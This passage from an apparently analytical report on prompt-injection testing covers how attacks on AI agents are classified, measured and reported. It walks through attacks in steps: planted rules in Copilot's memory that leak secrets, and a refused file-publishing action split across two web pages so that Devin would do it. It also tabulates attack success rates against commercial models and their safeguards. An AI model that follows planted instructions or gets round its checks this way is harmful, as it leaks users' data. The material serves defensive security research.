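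The model only prints text here, without calling a tool, and the leak depends on what displays that text. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a 2024 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, described the address lookup as specific to the macOS Terminal. The terminal in the code editor VS Code instead showed a clickable link that could carry data, and asked the user before opening it. An application could prevent all of this by printing control characters as visible text. According to Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026), Apple has now changed Terminal to stop the lookup.

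So the same application, spreadsheet and question can leak data on one Mac but not on a more recently updated one. An engineer who tried to reproduce the leak on Linux, or asked about the wrong customer, would probably conclude that the report was mistaken. The label "conditional" would help with the customer but not with the terminal. The terminal doesn't fit any of the nine dimensions, so a report could cover every row of the table above and still omit it.

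### Sources the system trusts

The source label records the trust level that the system's policy assigns to a source, even if the source doesn't deserve it. If a company's assistant treats only internal mail as trusted, a planted sentence is labeled trusted when a colleague sends it and untrusted when someone outside the company does.

Information-flow control, one of the stronger defences against injection, relies on these labels. It tracks where each piece of data came from and limits which actions untrusted data can influence. These limits can stop an outsider's invoice from making the assistant send an outside email, but they may not stop the same instruction if it comes from a dishonest employee or from a trusted file that an outsider has edited. Trusting fewer sources also makes the assistant less useful, because it can't summarise an invoice without letting the invoice influence the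 summary.

Rehberger demonstrated the problem using an agent skill, a package of instructions that a user installs for an agent to load when needed. He took a legitimate skill about security practices from a repository curated by OpenAI and added an instruction in invisible characters. When a user invoked the skill, Claude read the added instruction and ran a command of the attacker's choosing. The user had chosen to install the skill, so a defence aimed at untrusted material would not have applied.

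A report therefore has to give the trust policy as well as the source. "The instruction was in an email" isn't enough if the system treats some emails differently from others. Benchmarks often leave this out. Chang and colleagues had to mark the source label as unknown for AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents, and for IPIArena, which comes from a large public competition. They also left the source label out of their own automatic labelling and experiment, so they support this dimension more with argument and examples than with measurement.

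### Instructions that stay

An attack can also change the agent's stored memory, preferences, skills or configuration. For example, the attacker could plant an instruction to save a rule that every invoice should go to an outside address, instead of asking for a copy of one invoice. If the assistant saves the rule, deleting the original invoice won't remove it. The rule may also gain authority, because it arrived in untrusted mail but may return in later sessions as part of the assistant's trusted memory. Information-flow control that covers only the first session won't track the rule into later ones.

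Rehberger found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. As Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes it, the attack started from a document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein. It needed the following sequence:

1. The user gave Copilot the document and asked for a summary. Copilot wrote a normal one and ended by asking whether the information was helpful.
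2. The user replied "yes" or "no". Either answer made Copilot save the attacker's rule to its memory.
3. At some later time, possibly in a different conversation, the user pasted in a password or code. Copilot then displayed a small web page that loaded a font from the attacker's server, with the secret written into the font's address.

Waiting for the user's reply made the attack more reliable, as it often got around Copilot's guardrails. This likely worked because the request to save a memory then followed a message from the user instead of a document.

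Besides the right sequence of steps, the attack needed a version of Copilot that had a memory, which was on by default for businesses, and that could display web pages and fetch fonts from outside. Rehberger points out that "Copilot" can mean many products with different tools and safeguards. The Outlook version had no memory when he last checked. The attack's effect also depended on the date. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed on 6 December 2025 but resolved the font route only on 5 March 2026, so a rule stored before December could presumably have kept leaking secrets until March unless the user deleted it.

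The public description includes very little of this. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists the flaw as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, with high attack complexity and "user interaction" required. A deployer cannot tell from this that the interaction was a one-word reply, or that someone should check stored memories after installing the fix.

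In August 2026, Microsoft patched a related flaw with a different trigger in Copilot Personal, its consumer product. According to the United Nations University, asking Copilot to summarise a web page was enough to make it store the attacker's directives. These survived password changes, sign-outs and switches to another device. The business version did not have this flaw. Both attacks target the memory of products called Copilot, but advice to be careful about answering follow-up questions would have helped only with the first.

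For such attacks, a tester has to report what was in memory at the start, whether the attack changed it, and what the assistant did in later sessions. Many tests start every run with an empty memory, as in the specified claim about the bookkeeper's assistant. This is good practice for comparing runs, but it means the 12 successes in 100 don't cover rules that take effect a week later.

### An attack in two pages

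Fragmentation depends on how many inputs the attacker supplies, regardless of how many steps the agent takes. A web page with instructions for ten actions counts as one input.

Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes an attack on Devin, Cognition's coding agent, that needed two web pages. Devin has a tool that opens a port, a network entrance to the machine it works on, to the public internet, and could use it without a person's approval. Rehberger, who carried out the attack, first tried to get Devin to publish its files in one step, and Devin refused. He then split the work between two pages, and Devin followed both without objecting. The first page led it to start a web server for its files, which nobody outside could reach yet, and to visit the second page. The second led it to open the server to the internet and leak the new address.

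A filter that inspected each page separately might have passed them both, since developers often start local servers and share previews. A useful report would need to include both pages, because the first alone starts a server that no outsider can reach, and the second alone opens a port with no files behind it. The user also had to set a task that sent Devin to the first page, such as investigating a software issue. Chang and colleagues nevertheless class the attack as unconditional, because neither page stated a condition.

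Rehberger reported the flaw to Cognition in April 2025. The company acknowledged the report but did not answer his questions about a fix, and he published after more than 120 days. He recommended that a person approve such actions outside the chat, which would protect against this attack however many pages it used.

### What the attacker wants and what happens

The last three dimensions compare the attacker's aim with the user's task. An instruction to replace the invoice summary with an advertisement is off-topic, while one to report a lower total is on-topic. An instruction to pay the invoice adds an action, but reporting a false total changes only the content of a summary the assistant was already going to write. The false total also leaves the user's task undone, because the user wanted the real total.

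Content-only injections can be more serious than the name suggests. Chang and colleagues put both the Copilot and the terminal cases in this category, and both leaked confidential data. A payment to the wrong account is also content-only if the user had asked for a payment, and a check on the names and order of tool calls would not detect it.

The hardest attacks to notice may be those that change only the content of the assistant's response and still let it complete the user's task. Suppose someone asks for the email addresses of everyone invited to an event, and the assistant lists them correctly but adds a false address for technical support. The assistant takes the expected actions and answers the question correctly, so checks on either will pass.

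These labels all describe what the attacker intends, which may differ from what the agent does. An attack designed to leave the user's task intact can confuse a weak model so badly that it never finishes the task, which makes the attack look disruptive. If testers labelled attacks by outcome, the same text could fall into different categories on different models, or in different runs on one model. Chang and colleagues therefore label the intention and want testers to report outcomes separately. For the doctored invoice, a tester would write that the attacker wanted a correct summary and a copy sent out, then count how often the assistant sent the copy and how often it also produced the summary.

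Even the attacker's intention can be unclear without details of the system. In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the planted instruction is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of four OpenAI models that Chang and colleagues tried as automatic labellers, labelled the instruction content-only because it changed only the recipient and the amount. The human label was that it changed the agent's actions, perhaps because the agent would first have to look up the balance. The right label depends on what the bank's tools do, so a report should list them.

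### What the benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues used the nine dimensions to label the attacks in nine public benchmarks. Most attacks were visible, readable, unconditional and contained in a single input, and most did not try to change the agent's memory. The exceptions came mainly from benchmarks built to study one unusual property, such as Trojan Hippo, in which stored instructions take effect only when the user raises a related subject.

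A dataset's size was a poor guide to its variety. LLMail-Inject, which comes from a competition to attack an email assistant, contains 208,095 distinct attacks but only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues labelled the scenarios rather than the individual attacks. This is reasonable for properties such as the attacker's goal, but it leaves out how contestants worded their attacks.

Checking all 512 combinations would be impractical, so they looked at pairs. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of categories, for 144 in total. The nine benchmarks together missed 19 of these, or 13%. The gaps were concentrated where an attack would need two of the less common properties at once. Of the 36 such combinations, 15 were missing, compared with 4 of the other 108.

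Six well-chosen attacks are enough to cover every pair of dimensions if all combinations are feasible. The first attack has the common category on every dimension. For each dimension, a different set of three of the other five attacks has the rarer category. Any two of these sets overlap without being identical, so all four combinations appear for every pair. The benchmarks contain hundreds of thousands of attacks but miss 19 combinations, which suggests that their designers were not trying to vary these properties together. This does not show that the missing combinations are dangerous, since nobody has tested them.

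### Forty rewritten attacks

To test whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took all 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite, which simulates office work, and picked one attack at random for each. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, on-topic and content-only, then ran both sets on an agent using a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the 40 original attacks succeeded, but 7 of the rewritten ones did (17.5%).

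They also tried four defences, and in an appendix repeated the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the share of the 40 rewritten attacks that succeeded:

| Defence | How it works | GPT-5.6 Luna | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 17.5% | 25% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, and applies rules to tool calls | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task | 20% | 20% |
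| DeBERTa detector | Classifies incoming text with a small model | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions | 7.5% | 5% |

Meta SecAlign-70B, a separate model trained to resist injection, also failed on 17.5% of the rewritten attacks.

The defences differed greatly in how much work the agent could still complete. With no defence, GPT-5.6 Luna had completed every user task in the original set. On the rewritten cases, it completed 90% of the user tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 27.5% with CaMeL. The detector let through as many attacks as PromptArmor, even though the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. CaMeL's low attack rate is weaker evidence of protection than it appears, because an attack that only alters the content of the agent's work may have little to alter if the agent rarely finishes anything.

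MELON's result is consistent with conditional instructions not taking effect in its masked run. But with only 40 cases, MELON's 20% and the undefended 17.5% differ by a single successful attack. All three properties also changed together, and the generator could alter the user's task as well as the planted text, so the experiment cannot show whether the condition, the topic or the content-only aim made the difference. That would require tests that change one thing at a time.

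The main experiment used one base model, which Chang and colleagues chose partly because it had resisted all 40 original attacks. The attack success rate could therefore only stay at zero or rise. Results in the appendix ease this concern somewhat. With no defence, attack success rose from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. These were single trials on the same 40 pairs of cases, and Chang and colleagues present the increases as descriptive comparisons, not as the effect of changing the labels.

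The rewritten attacks may also have milder goals. In an example they give elsewhere, the original attack asks the agent to email every file in the user's cloud storage to a stranger, and the content-only version asks it to add a misleading support address to its reply. An agent that refuses the first and follows the second has not necessarily become less safe in any way its owner cares about, so a report needs to state the attacker's goal alongside the success rate. Still, seven successes are enough to show that a score of zero on AgentDojo's own attacks doesn't mean an agent resists injection in general.

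### Sorting attacks by their wording

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents a very different taxonomy, PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections only by how the attacker builds the text. The doctored invoice can illustrate all six classes. The attacker could simply order the assistant to forward the invoice, format the order to look like a system message, encode it, claim to be the head of accounts, tell the assistant that it is in a special mode, or dictate how its reply must begin. One attack can belong to several classes.

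Five of these six versions would probably get the same labels on Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions, and only the encoded one would differ. If the attacker moves an unchanged sentence from a stranger's email to a colleague's, or the bookkeeper asks for a payment instead of a summary, those labels can change while the PIAtlas class stays the same. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave out the attacker's goal and the route by which the text arrives, and treat memory poisoning as a new route for familiar wording.

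The two schemes also classify some attacks differently. Chang and colleagues classify the appointment attack with the rigged sum as unconditional, but PIAtlas counts rigged conditions as conditional triggers. An instruction in an HTML comment and one in invisible characters are both "hidden" under the nine dimensions. PIAtlas treats the comment as a matter of delivery, which its taxonomy doesn't cover, and treats invisible characters that reach the model as a form of obfuscation. The words "conditional" and "hidden" are therefore ambiguous in a report unless it names the scheme or, better, describes what the attacker did.

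Damianakis and Psounis also found that the agent benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences, including AgentDojo, contained only two to four of the six classes. Attackers in the LLMail-Inject competition could adjust their attacks to the defences they faced. In a sample of 4,000 of their attack templates, 69% used obfuscation and 76% imitated a trusted source, compared with 5% and 35% in the other benchmarks. The attackers' figures come from one competition, and a language model assigned the labels, although they agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 300.

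A prompt injection's effect depends on more than its wording. Damianakis and Psounis also examined 13 public incidents and found that many relied on how the injection was delivered, which PIAtlas leaves out. The nine dimensions are the better starting point for a vulnerability report because they cover the user's task and the system, which a deployer can check against their own installation. An engineer testing a filter would also want the PIAtlas classes.

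Neither scheme records how hard the attacker worked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's prewritten emails almost never worked, while tuning nearly always produced one that worked. But both kinds of email would probably get much the same labels on the nine dimensions, and PIAtlas explicitly leaves out how an attacker finds the text.

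## How much do the attacker, the interface and the safeguards change the result?

In an experiment published in January 2025 and updated that December, CAISI measured how much an attacker's effort can matter. The agents ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is long out of date, but CAISI kept it fixed while improving the attacks, so the attacker's contribution is easy to see.

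### One model, better attacks

CAISI used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. In the office setting, the strongest standard attack hijacked it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise, an organised attempt to break a system, and wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks. On the tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

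The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red team had developed them only on office tasks. An attacker who knows which model a company uses may therefore need to know very little else about the company.

The 11% was a real improvement on the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted known attacks much less well. But a report that gave only this figure would have understated by a factor of seven how often an attacker willing to study the model succeeded.

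CAISI also looked at what the attacker was trying to achieve. It added injection tasks that AgentDojo lacked, such as running an untrusted program and stealing data in bulk, and then compared five tasks:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious script
- send a stranger a two-factor login code
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
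- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom

In CAISI's tests, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, succeeded often. The bulk theft succeeded much less often but would be a disaster for the user. An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom, so two agents could both score 57% and pose very different risks. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

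### What the competitors could see

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition in which attackers broke all 13 models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

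Each scenario started in the middle of a conversation, for example after a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email, file or web page contained a blank for the attacker to fill. The attacker could read the whole conversation up to that point and see which tools the agent had already used. They also knew the exact action the agent had to take, including the details of the tool call. They could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging.

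An attacker who mails an invoice to a stranger's office has almost none of this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

"Upper bound" accurately describes the attackers' information, but it could mislead a reader about the success rates. The denominator counts every attempt, including novices' attempts and abandoned first drafts, which a competent attacker would not send to a real target. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models against the same models, at least half worked again. Someone who already has a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 should expect a success rate far above 0.5%.

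The judging criteria also lowered the rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the other criteria, which gives the 8.5%. A company that wants to know how often money leaves its account should use the 16%, since the money is gone whether or not the agent tells the user.

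The models are also hard to compare because participants chose what to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and they could reuse a trick that worked on one model against another. GPT-5.1 was added partway through. Three models could not read images, so they were left out of the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

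Gray Swan reduced some of this bias by hiding the models' names and randomising which one each participant saw first. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. They conclude that the differences in success rate mostly reflect the models, but warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of real-world security. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model. That seems reasonable when success rates differ seventeenfold, but much less so when they differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

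The origin of an attack also matters. The 44 benchmark attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark of recycled attacks can therefore make the same model look safe or unsafe, depending on which models the attacks came from.

### Coding tools, screens and browsers

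In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, where the model looks at a screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, "that same attack" had a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

The figures match Anthropic's system card, but the attacks were different, so much of the gap that VentureBeat attributed to the interface may be due to the attacker. Anthropic ran two evaluations with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. For the graphical interface, Anthropic asked for a stronger version of Shade because the old one no longer succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The old version also scored 0% against Claude Opus 4.6 with that setting, so on the graphical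 interface alone, the stronger attacker raised the result from 0% to 78.6%.

VentureBeat's two figures also use different units. The 17.8% is for an attacker with a single attempt, while the 78.6% is the share of the attacker's goals that Shade reached at least once in 200 attempts. That share corresponds to 11 of 14 goals, and 14 is the number of computer-use test cases in Anthropic's later cards.

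Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results by attempt and by scenario for three interfaces. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All four models used extended thinking and had no extra safeguards.

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Browser, 10 attempts per scenario |
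| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use (0.56% and 0.54%). But the coding successes are spread over a third of the scenarios, while all the computer-use successes come from one. An engineer could probably deal with the computer-use problem by studying that one scenario. The coding problem is wider, which the per-attempt rates don't show.

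The models also rank differently from column to column. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 are close in coding and computer use, but Mythos 5 fails eight times as often in the browser, so its coding score is a poor guide to its risk there. Extended thinking has no consistent effect either. It cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

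The difference between two columns does not isolate the effect of the interface, because the attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts also changed. Comparisons between cards are even less reliable. In February, Anthropic reported that 0.29% of browser attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, about a hundredth of the July figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Between the two reports, Anthropic replaced 389 scenarios with 129 others, selected so that the model always saw the attack, so the two figures cannot show whether the newer model was more vulnerable.

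*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, provides a cleaner test of the interface. Nguyen and colleagues ran 19 models on 40 tasks with 56 kinds of attack, for a total of 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without defences. A harness is the program that passes text and tool calls between a model and its computer, and most runs used a simple one that let the model run one command per turn. They then took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in this harness and replayed them in two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 of the combinations (22%) succeeded again.

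This probably overstates the protection that the commercial harnesses give. Nguyen and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already worked once, and some of those would have failed on a second try even in the original harness. The agents also completed few of their tasks in some of the new combinations (GPT-4o mini finished 13.6% in Codex CLI), and an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to do harm. But a fall of more than three-quarters is hard to explain by chance alone, and a tester who names only the model leaves out the harness, which also matters.

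*INFUSE* also shows that a spending cap can make a model look robust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, 3.2%, compared with an average of 19.6%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this is not a sign of robustness, because the cap cut many of its runs short. The 3.2% is also based on a language model's judgment of the runs. A program that checked the same runs for concrete evidence, such as stolen files or changed passwords, counted 11.4% as successful attacks.

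### Safeguards around the model

The largest effect in Anthropic's July card comes from auto mode, which combines two safeguards. Probes check what the tools return and flag text that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier blocks tool calls that seem dangerous. With auto mode on, the attack success rate in the browser fell from 31.5% to 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 29.7% to zero for Claude Mythos 5.

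No attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode either. The Decoder reported this as a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and wrote that, according to Anthropic, the model is nearly immune "in its own software". That qualifier is important because, without the safeguards, attackers broke the same model in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

Anthropic ran the browser test in its Claude Cowork product, which always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off, so no Cowork customer has the setup that produced the 3.70% figure. The 0% figure is for the safest setup available. The setup of a customer who leaves auto mode off falls between these two, and the browser table has no column for it.

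The attacks may also have been somewhat out of date. In a later card, Anthropic says that its browser attacks came from testing Claude Opus 4.7 and that it then applied them to newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody had tuned them to Claude Opus 5 or to auto mode. CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a good reason not to assume that the result would stay at zero if an attacker did tune them.

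Probes alone helped much less in some settings. They reduced the coding rate for Claude Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, but the computer-use rate for Claude Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Nguyen and colleagues also found uneven results when they tested five defences on attacks and tasks chosen because agents often failed on them. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. With Llama Guard or Qwen Guard, two commonly used safety classifiers, about 44% still succeeded, compared with 14.3% when the agent was instructed not to follow planted instructions. Rewording the incoming text helped on average but made GPT-4o mini and one of the Qwen models slightly more vulnerable.

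### A safeguard that let attacks through

A safeguard against one danger can make another worse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes classifiers that monitor for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the product can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Claude Opus 4.8's abilities are less dangerous, but it is much easier to hijack.

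Anthropic first included this fallback in its injection tests in September. In the coding test, attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and broke 31 of the 40 scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The requests that reached Fable 5.1 may have been easier to handle, since the classifiers had let them through. But a comparison with the July card suggests that the fallback also affected the results. The rate for Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and 57% of its requests now went to the older model. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, stayed at 0.3%. Sonnet 5 serves as an approximate control, and its steady rate suggests that the attacker had not become stronger or the scenarios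 harder.

The fallback did no visible harm on Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from its competitions, where fewer than a quarter of requests to Fable 5.1 went to the older model. Attacks rarely succeeded against either model, and the success rates were about the same. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success. Anthropic could therefore truthfully call Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on that benchmark while also reporting that Shade had broken it in more than three-quarters of the coding scenarios.

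Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled some earlier tests. Runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because Anthropic had changed the default setting and the test program didn't specify one. Even careful testers can make this mistake, so it is safer to record the settings each run used than the settings planned for it.

### The model or the product?

"Fable 5.1 is vulnerable to prompt injection in coding" could be a claim about the trained model or about the product, which includes the classifiers and the older model behind them. The September figures show that the product is vulnerable but provide little evidence about the trained model. Retraining Fable 5.1 to fix the vulnerability would target the wrong model.

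The dispute over the June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was partly about the same ambiguity. The two are the same model, but Fable 5, which was for the public, had stricter safeguards than Mythos 5, which was for approved customers.

The government's side of the argument is partly guesswork, but there is a reasonable case for treating the Amazon researchers' jailbreak as evidence about the model. Only the safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic reserves for customers it has checked. If users can get past them by asking the model to "fix" code instead of reviewing it, the safeguards do a poor job of hiding a dangerous ability. An official who believes this has little reason to care how well the product handles other requests. This view would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which a claim about Fable 5's safeguards alone would not.

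Anthropic treated the researchers' report as a narrow claim about the product. The researchers had found a way to get one kind of help, not a universal jailbreak. People can use Fable 5 only through Anthropic's safeguards, so what matters is how much harm someone can do with all of them in place, and one success doesn't show how much that is.

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument. The Amazon result shows that Fable 5, with its June safeguards, would find vulnerabilities if someone asked in the right way, but not that the safeguards fail in general. The result is also an odd basis for restricting Mythos 5, whose customers already had looser safeguards. A government worried about what the model can do would learn more from testing it with the safeguards removed. Officials may have done this, or had other evidence that they did not share.

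Anthropic does not always separate claims about a model from claims about a product. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it applied Mythos 5's results on attacks against agents to Fable 5 "by extension". That is fair for the model they share, but it was a poor guide to the product in at least one setting. Shade succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts against Mythos 5 in July, and in 9.70% against Fable 5 in September, when Claude Opus 4.8 handled nearly all of Fable 5's requests.

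Fallbacks complicate jailbreak reports too. If a product passes a blocked request to an older model, a tester may receive a harmful answer that the newer model did not write. The answer would still show a weakness in the product, but it would be evidence only of what the older model can do, so the tester needs to record which model answered.

Whether something counts as a jailbreak also depends on what the developer wants the model to refuse, which Anthropic soon changed. Since July it has let Claude Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, and in September it allowed Fable 5.1 to do the same. It continued to block Opus 5 from searching compiled programs, which attackers do more often. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would probably not be a jailbreak of Fable 5.1, although the code exploiting a vulnerability might be. A critic could say that Anthropic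 began allowing what its safeguards had already failed to block. Anthropic says that finding flaws in source code mostly helps defenders. Either way, a report that describes the output is more likely to stay informative after the policy changes than one that only says "jailbreak".

The same confusion affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol" without specifying the interface, attacker or safeguards. Gray Swan's benchmark is much more specific, but for the July card it tested Claude models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. In that test, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and a 2.0% chance against Claude Opus 5. Any hidden safeguards would presumably have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, so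 Claude Opus 5's lead is probably real. If GPT-5.6 Sol had done better, it would have been impossible to tell whether the model or its safeguards were responsible.

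## How often must an attack succeed before a system counts as vulnerable?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 5 had success rates of 0.2% for an attacker with one attempt and 2.0% for an attacker with 15. The tester who wrote the specified claim about the bookkeeper's assistant set the threshold at 1 success in 100 runs. By that threshold, Opus 5 is vulnerable to an attacker with 15 attempts but not to an attacker with one.

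A threshold means little without an attempt budget, *k*, the number of tries an attacker gets before the tester records the outcome. Even with *k* fixed, no single threshold suits every system, because the right one depends on how many attacks a deployment will face and how much harm each success would do. The deployer usually knows both better than the tester does, but also needs a reliable success rate, and many published rates are misleading.

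### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate like the survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug are alive after three years, doctors want to know what this implies for everyone else with the disease. The survival rate among all such patients is the *estimand*, the quantity doctors are trying to learn, and the 65% is an estimate of it.

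The quantity to estimate for an attack is its probability of success, which the threat model has to define. Chouldechova and colleagues want a threat model to specify the success criterion, the distribution of goals, and the conditions. For the doctored invoice, the success criterion might be that a copy reaches the outside address. The distribution of goals covers what thieves want from a company's mail and how common each aim is. The conditions include the attacker's knowledge and limits, such as having only one email and no chance to rehearse.

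Two success rates are comparable only if the quantities they are meant to estimate (their estimands) are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first requirement, however many patients it enrolled. A confidence interval wouldn't fix this, because it accounts only for sampling error.

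Reports can also calculate success rates with different denominators. According to Dziemian and colleagues, participants in Gray Swan's competition submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Most jailbreak papers instead report the share of *goals* that an attacker reached at least once.

### Many tries against one

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

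1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success rate per try | 15 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% | 39% | 98% |
| 12% | 85% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

The last column comes from a real comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak method that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They tried 49 settings and sampled eight replies with each, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it was a success. They compared this method with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which runs a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to the request. For that method, they sampled one reply to the resulting prompt. On Llama 2 13B, an old model from Meta, Generation Exploitation scored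 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

It may be, but those figures can't show it. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives the rival method 392 tries, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

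Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with about 50 tries per method. As a baseline, they sent each plain harmful request once, and 31% succeeded on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to that model 50 times each, on a setting that made its replies highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

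The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of these jailbreaks apparently did worse than asking again. Llama 2 is obsolete, and its scores are not evidence about current models, but the flaw in the method would mislead in the same way on any model whose replies vary.

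### When tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Readers can check this against Gray Swan's results, for which Anthropic reports success rates for one attempt and for 15. The table includes figures from Anthropic's September card, for which Gray Swan used a larger set of attacks.

| Model and card | One attempt, reported | 15 attempts, predicted | 15 attempts, reported |
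| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
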